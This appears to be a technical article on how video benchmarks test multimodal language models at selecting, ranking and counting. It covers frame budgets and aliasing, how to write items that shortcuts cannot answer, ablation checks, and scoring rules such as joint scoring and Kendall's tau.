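# Testing Multimodal Language Models on Selecting, Ranking and Counting in Video

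## What selecting, ranking and counting in video require of a model

A multimodal large language model, or multimodal model for short, takes images or video frames as input along with text and answers in text. In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list video search, robotics, assistive technology, sports analytics and traffic monitoring among the uses for models that can handle video. A fluent description of a clip easily impresses people but is hard to grade, so researchers also ask questions with one right answer. Three kinds closely test what a model took from the footage: picking the right item from a set, putting items in order, and counting them. A child could answer most of these questions, but each kind requires something different of a model, and all three depend on how much of the video the model received.

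### How video enters a model

A video is a sequence of still frames, often 30 per second, so a 40-second clip may hold 1,200 of them. Multimodal models usually receive only a sample. Google's Gemini models take one frame per second by default, according to Google's documentation. Molmo2, built by Clark and colleagues, takes two per second up to a maximum number of frames, and for longer videos it spaces that number of frames evenly over the whole length. It always includes the last frame, because most players leave that frame on screen when the video ends. A model's frame budget is the number of frames it gets and the rule for choosing them.

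A vision encoder, a network trained on images, then divides each frame into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. A smaller network, the connector, condenses these lists and converts them into visual tokens, which have the same format the language model uses for pieces of words. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, write this step as z = P(E(x)), where x is the sampled frames, E the encoder, P the connector and z the resulting tokens. Model designers choose how much the connector condenses. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector of Qwen3-VL turns each two-by-two block of patches into one token. Molmo2 does the same for still images but pools three-by-three blocks for video, which can have many frames.

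The model also needs the time of each frame, and several recent models simply include it as text. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that encodes every sampled frame as a separate image and puts a timestamp in ordinary text before that frame's tokens. Qwen3-VL puts a written time before each group of frames. The language model therefore receives alternating times and frames, along with the question.

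From there on the model does what language models always do, which is to produce text one token at a time. In the notation of Meng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Remember, Reason*, the probability of an answer y given the input x is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

so each token depends on the video, the question and the tokens already written. The number in "20 lunges" comes out by the same route as the word "lunges". Nothing in this standard design forces the number to come from a tally, and a model can write a plausible number without having counted anything.

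Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight (or "open") model, such as Qwen3-VL or Molmo2, and run it on whatever frames they choose. A commercial model is available only through its maker's service, and often little is known about how it is built. For example, *CountVideoBench* (2026), a test of counting objects in video, notes that the architectures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are undisclosed. Some models have a thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before they answer. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example questions with correct answers, while reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

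### Three questions about one clip

A 40-second clip might show a woman doing 20 reverse lunges on a mat, one every two seconds. In each lunge, she steps one foot back, lowers herself until her back knee almost touches the floor, and returns to standing. She steps back with her left leg for the first ten lunges and with her right leg for the last ten.

In a selection task, a model answers a question by picking one item from a given set, as in "Which exercise is this: a forward lunge, a reverse lunge, a split squat or a step-up?" The items here are action names, but in other tests they are captions, frames or whole clips. The model must tell similar things apart, and how similar they are depends on the distractors, the wrong options. If the distractors were swimming, cooking and driving, any frame would be enough to answer the question. But forward lunges, reverse lunges and split squats look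 nearly the same at the lowest point, with one foot in front, one behind and both knees bent. They differ in the step, which goes forward in a forward lunge and backward in a reverse lunge, while in a split squat the feet stay where they are. To tell them apart, a model has to connect the standing pose with what follows it.

Such a question is fine-grained, meaning that the answer depends on a detail that a summary of the video would leave out. For example, "A woman does leg exercises on a mat" is a good summary of the clip, but it doesn't help in choosing between the lunges.

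Selection can also involve a search. In *Needle in a Video Haystack*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) insert an unrelated image or subtitle into a video for one second and ask which of four candidates appeared. The candidates may be easy to tell apart, but the model has to find the right second. Meng and colleagues see this as a general difficulty of long videos, where most frames repeat one another and the decisive evidence may appear only briefly.

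"Which came first, the left-leg lunges or the right-leg lunges?" is a question about ordering, which means ranking by time. The model must recognise both movements, but that is not enough. Playing the clip backwards would show the same poses in the same numbers but reverse the right answer. The model therefore has to keep track of which frames came earlier, and this gets harder quickly as the number of items grows. Two movements allow two orders, while the four inserted items in the ordering questions of Zhao and colleagues allow 24.

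Ranking by degree is a different task from ordering events by time, though the answers take the same form. Given two clips, a model might be asked which woman lunges faster or which has the better technique, and position on the timeline no longer matters. To compare speeds, the model needs to relate the change in pose to the time that passed. To compare skill, it has to weigh depth, balance and the path of the knee against a standard of good form that neither video shows. A model could order events by time without a mistake and still be unable to tell who lunges well, so a score on ordering is little evidence of how well it ranks by degree. Wu and colleagues likewise list order and speed as separate properties that tests of temporal understanding examine.

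"How many lunges does she do?" is a counting task, a question answered by a whole number. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) distinguishes counting sharply from recognition. Recognising an action means judging what is present, whereas counting means registering each occurrence and adding it to the ones before, so no single moment of the video contains the answer. *Your VLM is not good at counting pushups* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction ("VLM", for vision-language model, is another name for a multimodal model). One frame can often show that somebody is doing squats, but counting them requires finding where each squat begins and ends, even when the pace varies or the camera moves.

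Counting also requires a definition of one repetition. Khoshnoodi and Bargal define a repetition as starting when the body leaves a rest pose and ending when it returns to one. The repetition includes its first instant but not its last, so the standing pose between two lunges belongs only to the later one. Under this definition, a half-finished lunge at the end of a clip is not counted.

*The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) names four ways a model can reach a wrong total: it misses events, confuses their timing, loses its place in the sequence, or makes a mistake only when adding up. Any of these could produce the answer "18" to the lunge question. The researchers also vary the number of events separately from their rate, since the two tend to be confounded in everyday footage. Twenty lunges in 20 seconds would double the rate in the example without changing the number,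 while 40 lunges in 80 seconds would double the number at the same rate. Fast events are easy to miss between frames, and a long series makes it harder to keep a running total.

Counting objects raises nearly the opposite problem from counting events. One good frame may be enough to count the dumbbells beside a mat. But if the camera pans away and back, the model must recognise the dumbbell at second 30 as the one it saw at second 5 to avoid counting it twice. Clark and colleagues address this in training by giving each distinct object a number that it keeps from frame to frame. With events, the model may have to count two identical-looking frames separately, since the twelfth lunge looks just like the eleventh but is a new one. The counting task of Zhao and colleagues is somewhere in between. It asks how many times a given object appears, so one picture shown on three occasions counts as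 three.

Events also differ in whether they leave visible evidence. If someone sets cups on a table one by one and they all stay in view, the last frame shows the total. A lunge ends in the pose in which it began, so the last frame doesn't show how many lunges there were. Baskar and colleagues built this contrast into their test videos. Some show changes of state that stay visible until the next change, and others show blinks that vanish.

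The answer format does not determine which ability a question tests. Zhao and colleagues make all their questions multiple choice, including those on counting. Picking a count from four numbers still requires counting, provided the model has no shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without using the ability under test.

### The frame budget

All of this assumes that the sampled frames show what the question is about. If a model receives 16 evenly spaced frames of the lunge clip, it gets one frame every 2.5 seconds. With 20 lunges, that is 0.8 frames per lunge, so at least four lunges appear in none of the frames. Khoshnoodi and Bargal gave most of their models 16 evenly spaced frames for clips of up to 20 repetitions. Wu and colleagues point out that no encoder can recover an event from a frame that was not sampled.

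The sampled frames miss some lunges and also make the motion look slower than it is. Suppose the first frame, at second 0, shows the woman standing. The next, at 2.5 seconds, falls a quarter of the way through her second lunge and shows her on the way down. The frame at 5 seconds shows the lowest point of the third lunge, the one at 7.5 seconds shows her coming up from the fourth, and at 10 seconds she is standing again. Together, these frames look like one slow lunge lasting ten seconds, and the whole set of 16 looks like four. A careful person who saw only those stills would answer "four", so it would be unfair to blame that answer on bad counting.

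Engineers call this effect aliasing, and an old result from sampling theory shows how to avoid it. *EchoPrune* (2026), a paper on making video models more efficient, states that a video's sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. Li and colleagues turn this into a rule for counting, that a video with N repetitions needs at least 2N frames. The lunge clip therefore needs at least 40 frames, or one per second.

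Two frames per cycle is a bare minimum. If the 40 frames fall on whole seconds, they show the woman standing, then low, then standing, and every lunge is visible. If they fall on the half-seconds instead, they show her halfway down, then halfway up, then halfway down. Those stills are almost identical, so the movement nearly disappears. Real exercise is also less even than this example, with pauses and quick drops. When selecting training clips, Li and colleagues judged fewer than three frames per repetition too few to tell the cycles apart.

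More frames cost more tokens. Google's documentation puts the price at 66 tokens per frame in low resolution and 258 otherwise. For the 40-second clip with its 20 lunges, that works out as follows:

| Frames | Gap between frames | Frames per lunge | Tokens at 66 per frame | Tokens at 258 per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 s | 0.8 | 1,056 | 4,128 |
| 40 | 1 s | 2 | 2,640 | 10,320 |
| 80 | 0.5 s | 4 | 5,280 | 20,640 |
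| 200 | 0.2 s | 10 | 13,200 | 51,600 |

A short clip fits in a model's context window, the most it can take in at once, even at the settings in the last row. An hour of video at five frames per second and 258 tokens per frame would take about 4.6 million tokens, several times the one-million-token window in Google's examples. Long videos therefore force a choice between many coarse frames and few detailed ones. Molmo2's two frames per second give four frames per lunge in the 40-second clip. But a ten-minute workout at the same pace has 300 lunges, and the maximum of 384 frames that Clark and colleagues use in testing leaves 1.28 frames for each.

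The stated number of frames can also make a model's input seem more detailed than it is. *TimeLens* (2025), a study of locating events in video, explains that Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, merges every two consecutive frames at the start of encoding. Forty frames of the lunge clip become 20 merged units, each combining a standing pose with a low one. Each unit may still contain information about the movement, but the language model no longer receives the two poses separately.

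A frame budget that is too small for one question can be enough for another. In the 16-frame sample, six frames from the first half of the clip show the left leg behind and six from the second half show the right leg behind, so the ordering question is still easy to answer. If a model gets the order right and the count wrong on those frames, the cause may be the sampling rather than the model's ability to count. Whether a brief event is sampled at all can depend on chance. With frames 2.5 seconds apart, a one-second stumble has a 40 percent chance of being captured. *Moment-Video* (2026), a test built around momentary events, makes clear that even a frame taken during an event may not show its direction, its repetitions or the change it brings about. These tests are meant to measure whether a model finds the right answer when it has enough frames to do so.

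Testers have usually been able to set the frame budget, or at least know it, but this is becoming less certain. Several recent Gemini models offer what Google calls agentic video understanding, in which the model navigates the video, selects which parts to load and adjusts the frame rate to suit the question. When asked to count lunges, it could in principle sample more frames from them. But Google accepts a custom frame rate only in the older, static mode, so testers using the agentic mode can't fix how many frames each lunge gets.

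## Writing test items that shortcuts cannot answer

A video test item has a clip, a question, an answer key and usually some answer options. A flaw in any of these can let a model score well without the ability being tested, or make a capable model fail. Test writers usually start with the clip because it limits what they can ask.

### Choosing the footage

One way to make test clips is to edit real videos. For VNBench, first released in 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a script to insert images and subtitles, which they call needles, into 150 videos of 10 to 180 seconds from three public collections. They made nine items from each video: three on retrieval (finding one needle, which is a selection task), three on ordering four needles, and three on counting. Because the script places the needles, it can also generate the questions and answer key without anyone watching the videos. The questions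 don't depend on the original footage, so one video can serve all three tasks.

GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, got 95.3 percent of the retrieval items right, 73.4 percent of the ordering items and 24.5 percent of the counting items. All three tasks used the same footage, so harder footage can't explain the drop, but the needles differed. In a third of the counting items, the script pasted pictures onto part of the frame. GPT-4o got none of those right and scored about 36 percent on the rest.

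The weakness of this method is its lack of realism. A fruit that appears for one second in an unrelated video is unlike anything in normal footage, and putting four fruits in order requires no understanding of movement. Zhao and colleagues see their tests as a complement to tests based on real events, which they consider irreplaceable.

A program can also generate the whole scene, which gives the test writers an exact record of where every object is and when every event happens. The writers can change one thing at a time, as Baskar and colleagues did with the number and rate of events. But generated scenes tend to be simple and clean, so a good score on blinking shapes is weak evidence that a model will do well on phone videos of people doing lunges.

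Real footage with human annotations is closest to actual use but costs the most. For *TemporalBench*, Cai, Tan and colleagues (2024) sampled about 300 clips from each of several existing collections, including films, gymnastics and first-person video. They discarded clips that were mostly static or had several scene changes, and those longer than 20 seconds, which annotators struggle to describe in enough detail. They also removed the sound so that annotators could rely only on the picture. Paid workers who had passed a trial then described the clips, and the researchers corrected the descriptions and added missing details. This produced about 2,000 captions, from which they made about 10,000 questions.

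Some tests mix these sources. *TOMATO*, released in October 2024, has 1,484 questions on 1,417 videos, 805 of which its makers recorded or generated themselves. Filming new clips lets test writers control the movement while still showing real people.

### Writing the question

The wording of a question can give away its answer. In *TVBench*, Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) found many such cases in MVBench, a popular video benchmark. ChatGPT had played a large part in writing the items for 11 of its 20 tasks. In a task about opposite actions, some wrong options were impossible, such as removing something "into something", and others were "not sure", which was never right. In a task about unexpected events, the subject of the question sometimes appeared in only one option, so a model could pick that option without watching the video.

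For their own benchmark, TVBench, Cores and colleagues instead filled short, fixed templates from existing annotations. They also dropped questions about films and television series, since a model that has learned the character names of *House* from text can answer some of them from memory. Models can still guess when a question has no answer options. One open-ended benchmark includes the question "Which hand of the person in black wears a watch?", and "left" is a good guess because most people wear a watch on that hand.

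A question that tests understanding of time should also require information from more than one moment in the video. *The Shape of Time* (2026) reproduces an item from *TOMATO* about the direction in which a person's hand moved. The options are no movement, left, right, right then left, and left then right. The last two contain the same movements in opposite order, so detecting movement in both directions is not enough to choose between them. The wording is still ambiguous, because "left" could mean the viewer's left or the person's. A model could track the hand correctly and still be marked wrong.

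### Choosing the distractors

Distractors largely determine how hard a selection task is. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVAction*, measured this effect using EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a collection of 100 hours of first-person kitchen video with about 90,000 action segments and 4,000 types of action. They turned it into a multiple-choice test with five options per clip. In the easy version, they drew the four wrong options at random from other types of action. For the harder versions, they ran a specialist model, which only recognises actions, on each clip and used the four wrong actions it rated most likely.

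In one clip, somebody picks up a dish. The random distractors include washing hands and grating ginger, which a model can easily rule out from any frame. The hard ones include picking up a bowl, which a model can rule out only by looking more closely at the object, and placing a plate, which it can rule out only by knowing whether the hand is lifting or lowering. The table gives the percentage of right answers with random distractors and with distractors from two specialist models, AVION and TIM. Random guessing would score 20 percent.

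| Model | Random | From AVION | From TIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.6 | 56.7 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.0 | 44.2 | 37.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 65.0 | 40.0 | 35.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 59.3 | 37.1 | 32.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 68.8 | 33.6 | 28.9 |

GPT-4o's score fell 35 points between the easy version and the hardest. The ranking also changed. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was third with random distractors but last with TIM's, behind its much smaller version. So a score of 69 percent on the easy test is a poor guide to how well a model tells similar actions apart.

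However, some of the drop may occur because more than one option could fairly describe the same clip. One of the hard items offers both "take container" and "pick up tupperware", and another offers "move bowl", "put down bowls" and "put bowl in cupboard". Using a good specialist's errors as distractors makes items harder with little effort, but these distractors are also the most likely to be partly true, so someone should check them.

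Similarity can create a shortcut of its own. Cai and colleagues noticed that if every wrong option changes one small part of the right one, the right one sits in the middle of the set. For the lunge clip, the options might be:

- She steps back with her left leg ten times.
- She steps forward with her left leg ten times.
- She steps back with her right leg ten times.
- She steps back with her left leg twelve times.

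Most options have "back", most have "left" and most have "ten", so a model can find the correct answer, the first option, by combining the most common details without watching the video. Cai and colleagues avoid this by pairing the right caption with one wrong caption at a time. Another remedy is to use all four combinations of "back" or "forward" with "left" or "right", so that each word appears in exactly two options.

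For ordering tasks, the natural distractors are the same events in other orders. Cores and colleagues use two scenes, with the options "from A to B" and "from B to A". Zhao and colleagues shuffle four needles to get three wrong orders. Recognising the needles then doesn't help a model choose, but often it doesn't need the full order either. If the wrong orders are distinct random shuffles, the correct answer is the only option that begins with the right needle in 46 percent of items. A model that could identify only the first needle would answer all of those correctly, and by guessing among the options that begin with that needle in the other items, it would get about 71 percent right overall on a single try. VNBench requires the right choice under four arrangements of the options, which would cut this to about 49 percent if the model guessed afresh each time. Using only wrong orders that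 begin with the right needle would prevent this shortcut.

Numeric options can also hint at the correct answer. VNBench draws the wrong options for its counting items from a bell curve centred on the true count. If they fall below and above it equally often, the correct answer is the second-smallest of the four numbers 37.5 percent of the time. A model could beat the 25 percent chance level by always picking the second-smallest number, even if the options were shuffled. Cores and colleagues avoid this by using the same set of candidate numbers throughout a counting task and making each number correct equally often.

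### Fixing the true answer

A script that inserts needles into a video fixes the correct answer in advance, but only if the original video contains nothing similar. For example, an image of a banana would be a bad needle for a video of a fruit stall. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare each candidate image with the video's frames using CLIP, a network that rates how similar two images are, and discard the candidate if the similarity exceeds 0.7.

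Problems with human annotations usually arise at the boundaries of events. Somebody who reaches for a cup, hesitates and then lifts it has picked it up once, but annotators may disagree about when the action began. If the other hand puts down a spoon meanwhile, the order of the two actions depends on whether annotators compare starts or ends. Annotators may also disagree about whether to count a half-finished lunge. Test writers can state a rule in the question, such as Khoshnoodi and Bargal's definition of a repetition, or leave out clips where the answer depends on the rule. A second annotator who doesn't see the first one's answers will reveal many of these cases.

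A model can also be unable to determine the true answer because the event falls between the frames it receives. Zhao and colleagues found that, for models that sample a fixed number of frames, success at finding a needle was closely linked to whether the sample included it. Testers should confirm that the frames contain the evidence before blaming the model for a wrong answer.

### Checking for shortcuts

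Even careful writers miss shortcuts, so they test their items by running models with part of the input removed, such as the video or the order of its frames. If the score hardly falls, the removed part was not necessary. Video researchers had shuffled frames for this purpose since at least 2021, and in October 2024 two benchmarks for multimodal models built such checks into their design. *TOMATO* sets out three principles: several frames should help more than one, the order of the frames should matter, and the information should not be concentrated in a few frames. Cores and colleagues compared TVBench with MVBench by removing the video, all frames but one, or the frame order. The table shows how far above chance the models still scored, in percentage points.

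| Input | Model | MVBench | TVBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | Llama 3 70B | 10.8 | 1.4 |
| One random frame | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 | 3.0 |
| Shuffled frames | Tarsier-34B | 33.9 | 4.7 |

These results are for models from 2024. A newer model may find a clue that those models missed, so testers should repeat the checks with the models they want to compare.

#### The question without the video

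This check takes the least effort and has produced the most damaging results. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o answered up to 50 percent of the questions in two popular benchmarks, Video-MME and NExT-QA, with no video at all. *TEMPCORE* (Ok and Lee, 2025) reports accuracies of 20 to 50 percent across six benchmarks even with every frame replaced by a plain grey image. Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses, so the relevant figure is how far accuracy is above chance.

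Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, blanked the frames but kept their written timestamps, which still reveal the clip's length. Keeping the timestamps makes for a better check on counting items, because longer exercise clips tend to contain more repetitions and a model could make a decent guess from the length.

#### A single frame

On MVBench's "fine-grained action" task, GPT-4o scored 49 percent with one random frame and 51 percent with the video. Seeing the movement added almost nothing to its score, although the task's name suggests that it tests movement.

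In the single-frame test, Rahman used the first frame and pointed out that it gives away part of the answer to ordering questions, since it shows which event came first. A middle frame avoids this. A high single-frame score isn't always a flaw, because one frame can be enough for some questions, such as how many dumbbells lie beside the mat.

#### Shuffled frames

Shuffling a video's frames removes their order but keeps every picture. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82 percent of their accuracy across nine benchmarks after shuffling. Feng and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro improved on one benchmark. The 82 percent figure may understate the effect of shuffling, because accuracy includes lucky guesses. A model that falls from 50 to 41 percent on four-option questions keeps 82 percent of its accuracy but loses more than a third of its lead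 over the 25 percent expected by chance.

Many models receive the frames' timestamps as text. If the timestamps move with the frames when they are shuffled, a model can use them to work out the original order, so the check should leave the timestamps in their original positions or remove them.

Not every question about time depends on frame order. Rahman ran Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL on TempCompass, a benchmark with questions on five aspects of video. On speed questions, both models scored 11 points higher with the full video than with one frame, but correct order added only 5 points for Molmo2 and 1 for Qwen3-VL. On questions about the order of events, it added 33 and 30. Counting needles doesn't depend on order either, because shuffling whole frames leaves the number of needles unchanged. A shuffle check is therefore essential for ordering tasks but can mislead on counting tasks.

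#### Reversed frames

Reversing a video keeps the order of events clear but makes it the opposite of the original. A model that follows the order should then choose the answer that fits the reversed clip, which the original answer key counts as wrong. On TVBench, reversing the videos lowered Tarsier-34B's accuracy to 4.9 points below chance, which suggests that the items do test order.

A lower score on reversed clips could also mean only that the model's answers had become more random. Rahman therefore scored answers against both the original key and a reversed one, where "left" becomes "right" and "from A to B" becomes "from B to A". This method works best for movements that look equally natural in both directions. Rahman tested seven models on 95 reversed clips, and all did worse than on the originals. For six of them, 59 to 75 percent of the errors matched the answer for the forward version,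 compared with about 37 percent expected from random errors. When shown a building site in reverse, which looks like a demolition, models answered that somebody was constructing the building, relying more on their expectations about the world than on what the video showed.

Rahman also used reversal to find out where models get the order of frames from. Each visual token carries a position code, a number that marks its place in the sequence. Rahman reversed the frames but left the position codes in their original order, then asked a four-option question about which way things moved. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gave the direction visible in the reversed frames 61 percent of the time and the original direction 6 percent. Molmo2 of the same size gave the reversed direction 5 percent of the time and the original direction 62 percent, so its answers followed the codes. Both models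 score about 20 points higher with the full video than with a single frame, and the usual checks can't distinguish them. I would not call reliance on the codes a shortcut in the usual sense, because the codes and the pictures agree in normal video.

#### A constant answer

The simplest strategy is to give the same answer every time. In MVBench's action-counting task, "3" was correct for 90 of 200 questions, so always answering "3" scored 45 percent, close to the 46.5 percent scored by the best video model that Cores and colleagues tested. Test writers can detect this problem without running a model by calculating the score from always giving the most common answer. They should do the same for the most common option letter and, when the options are numbers, for the smallest, largest and middle values.

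Pairs of videos guard against several shortcuts at once. *TimeBlind* describes a design that uses paired videos and complementary questions to remove clues from still images and from wording. Two clips might show the same woman on the same mat, with the left-leg lunges first in one and last in the other. A model that always gives the same answer, or relies on the wording or one ambiguous frame, will then get one clip right and the other wrong.

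#### Sorting the items

Testers can also apply the checks to individual questions and keep those that pass. Feng and colleagues first set aside questions that both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered without the video. They classed a remaining question as independent of order if both models got it right before and after the frames were shuffled, and as dependent on order if either model got it right only with the frames in sequence. One run is weak evidence that a question depends on order, because a model guessing among four options will be right the first time and wrong the second 19 percent of the time.

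Ok and Lee sorted questions by comparing models' answers when given the frames most relevant to the question with their answers when given the least relevant ones. Across six benchmarks and eight small open models, only 8 to 33 percent of questions needed both the video and the right frames. The true share is probably higher, because questions that a model gets wrong with either set of frames also show no difference, and some of those may be good questions that are too hard for models of this size.

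### Test videos in the training data

Most annotated tests reuse videos that have been public for years, so a model may have trained on the videos and even on the questions. *Burn After Reading* (2025), which tests models on the order of events in image sequences, notes that it is unclear whether test data has leaked into the training of models such as GPT-4o, whose training data is undisclosed. The question-only check detects some memorised items, but not those where the model needs to see the video to recall the answer.

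Zhao and colleagues argue that inserted needles avoid the problem, since knowing the original video doesn't help. This stops being true if the finished items enter a model's training data, but the script can then make new ones. With real footage, writers can film new clips and keep the answers private. They can also edit an old clip so that its answer changes, for example by ending the lunge clip after the fourteenth lunge, so that a model that has memorised "20" will be wrong.

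### Measuring people

Testing people on the items helps check the items' quality. If attentive people who watch the whole clip often disagree with the answer key, the key or the question probably needs revision. Cores and colleagues collected a human baseline for TVBench for this purpose. Human scores also show how far models trail people. When TOMATO was released, the best model scored 57.3 points below people.

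Such a gap can be misleading if people watched the full video and the model received only a few stills. A person who saw only the 16-frame sample of the lunge clip would get the count wrong too. It is best to test people on both the full video and the model's frames. If they score 95 percent with the video and 60 percent with the frames, while the model scores 55 percent, most of the gap comes from the frame budget, and a better model could gain little without more frames.

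The other test conditions should also be the same for people and models. People should watch without sound if the model gets none, and testers should report whether people could pause and replay the video. *The Shape of Time* uses a prompt for *TOMATO* that requires the model to guess even when the frames are not enough, so people should have to guess too. For tasks such as ranking skill, people's knowledge of the sport also matters.

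Finally, tests should score people and models by the same rule. On *TemporalBench*, people scored 67.9 percent and GPT-4o 38.5 percent, but a caption counts as correct only when every comparison with a wrong caption is answered correctly. Each caption has about five comparisons, so if errors are independent, these scores correspond to roughly 93 and 83 percent on single comparisons. The human score looks low mainly because the rule is strict, though errors in the answer key may explain some of the 7 percent of comparisons that people missed.

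## Scoring the answers

Two reasonable rules for turning a model's answers into a score can disagree about which of two models is better. This happens most when the answer is an order or a count, because a wrong order or count is more likely to be nearly right than a wrong pick from four options.

### Selection

The usual score for a selection task is accuracy. If a test has N questions, and the model answers ŷ where the right answer is y, then

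accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[ŷ = y]

where Σ adds up over all questions and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Accuracy rewards every right answer equally, including the lucky ones. The chance level, the score expected from random guessing, is 1/k for questions with k options. It is 50 percent with two options, 25 percent with four and 12.5 percent with eight, the number that *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a general video benchmark, uses to limit lucky answers.

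Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)/k. A model that knows 60 percent of the answers scores 80 percent with two options, 70 percent with four and 65 percent with eight, so raw accuracies from tests with different numbers of options are not comparable. Solving for s gives a corrected score:

s = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

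The correction is rough. A model that rules out two of four options and then guesses will be right half the time, but its corrected score will be one third, the same as if it knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest at random.

#### Rotated answer options

Some models favour a particular letter whatever the question. To correct for this, testers can ask a four-option question four times, shifting every option by one place each time, and give credit only if the model picks the right option all four times. *Video-MME-v2* traces the idea to the image benchmark MMBench, and VNBench uses it for video. By ordinary accuracy, a model that always answers "A" or guesses at random scores 25 percent on average. Under this rule, always answering "A" scores zero, and random guessing succeeds with probability (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4 percent.

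The 0.4 percent figure assumes that the model guesses independently each time the options are rotated. But a model might choose "forward lunge" under every letter because forward lunges are common in its training data. If such choices are right a quarter of the time, the model still scores 25 percent after rotation. Rotation therefore doesn't replace the check with the video removed.

#### Joint scoring

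Joint scoring applies the principle behind rotation, which repeats one question, to different but linked questions. The model gets credit for a group only when it answers every question in it correctly. If it gets each question right with probability p, independently of the others, it passes a group of m questions with probability pᵐ. With p = 0.8, it passes a group of four about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

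Errors are rarely independent, though. A model with 80 percent accuracy would pass 80 percent of the groups if all its errors fell in the same fifth of them. If no group contained more than one error, 80 percent of the groups would contain one, and the model would pass only the remaining 20 percent. A model with 80 percent accuracy can therefore have a joint score anywhere from 20 to 80 percent.

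Joint scoring is most useful when a model could otherwise score well by always giving the same answer. *CCTVBench* (2026), a test on traffic videos, pairs a video of an event with one in which it doesn't happen, and asks two yes-or-no questions about each. The right answers are one "yes" and three "no", so a model that always says "no" gets 75 percent of the questions right but passes no group. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows "unclear" as an answer about the order of two actions, since the frames don't always make the order clear. A model that always answers "unclear" gets 48.7 percent of single questions right, but never gets both questions right in a pair where only one set of frames makes the order clear.

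Joint scoring is the main reason even people got only 67.9 percent on TemporalBench. Cai and colleagues also report accuracy on single comparisons, which was 89.7 percent for people and 75.7 percent for GPT-4o. Both figures are lower than the estimates that assume five independent comparisons per caption. One reason is that the number of comparisons varies, and a caption with only one or two is easy to pass. This also explains why random guessing passes 9.5 percent of the captions, although it would pass only about 3 percent if every caption had five comparisons.

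Some tests give partial credit for a group of questions. *Video-MME-v2* scores some of its groups of four by squaring the share of correct answers. In other groups, where each question builds on the one before, it counts only the correct answers before the first error. The table compares scores under these rules, in percent, assuming that answers are independent and that each correct answer before the first error earns a quarter of the credit.

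| Rule | Right, right, wrong, right | Model right 80% of the time | Guessing among four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 75 | 80 | 25 |
| Share right, squared | 56 | 68 | 11 |
| Steps before the first error | 50 | 59 | 8 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 41 | 0.4 |

The choice of rule matters most for weak models. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), a test on aerial footage in visible and infrared light, scored one set of answers from LLaVA-Video-7B by three of these rules. The model got 25.3 percent when scored by the share it got right, 8.4 percent with squaring and 2.2 percent with all-or-nothing scoring.

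Such a drop does not by itself show that a model is inconsistent. *Video-MME-v2* treats the ratio of group score to accuracy as a measure of robustness, and its best model falls from 66.1 to 49.4. But a model with 66.1 percent accuracy and randomly scattered errors would get almost the same score, 49.3, under the squared rule. A joint score is informative about consistency only when compared with the score that independent errors would give. A higher score means that errors cluster in the same groups, and a lower one means that they are spread more evenly across groups than chance would produce.

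### Ranking

The strictest score for a ranking task is exact order, the share of questions on which the model gets the whole sequence right. A random guess has a 1 in n! chance of putting n items in the right order, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. That is 1 in 24 for four items and 1 in 720 for the six shuffled frames that models sort in *ChronoVision* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

These figures assume that the model receives the items and only has to arrange them. If it picks from four ready-made orders, chance is 25 percent. In one task of *What Happens When*, the model has to name the four events itself from a list of 20, which allows 116,280 possible answers if no event repeats. An exact-order score of 25 percent would therefore equal chance in the multiple-choice version but be well above chance in the other two versions.

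Exact order gives a nearly perfect sequence the same zero as a reversed one. Other measures give partial credit, and each defines "nearly right" differently. The simplest is the share of items in the right position:

position score = (number of items in their correct place) / n

Kendall's tau looks at pairs instead. Four items form six pairs, and a pair is concordant if the model puts its two items in the right relative order and discordant if it doesn't. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

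τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau (τ) is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a complete reversal and 0 on average for random orders. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

Suppose the true order is ABCD and a model answers BACD. Two of the four positions are right, C and D. Of the six pairs, only A and B are in the wrong order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the model answers DABC, no position is right. The three pairs that include D are in the wrong order and the other three are in the right order, so τ = (3 − 3)/6 = 0.

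A third measure uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of items that appears in the same order in both sequences, with gaps allowed. For ABCD and DABC it is ABC, which gives a score of 3/4.

| Answer (true order ABCD) | Exact order | Right positions | Kendall's tau | Longest common subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACD | no | 2 of 4 | 0.67 | 3 of 4 |
| DABC | no | 0 of 4 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
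| DBCA | no | 2 of 4 | −0.67 | 2 of 4 |
| DCBA | no | 0 of 4 | −1 | 1 of 4 |

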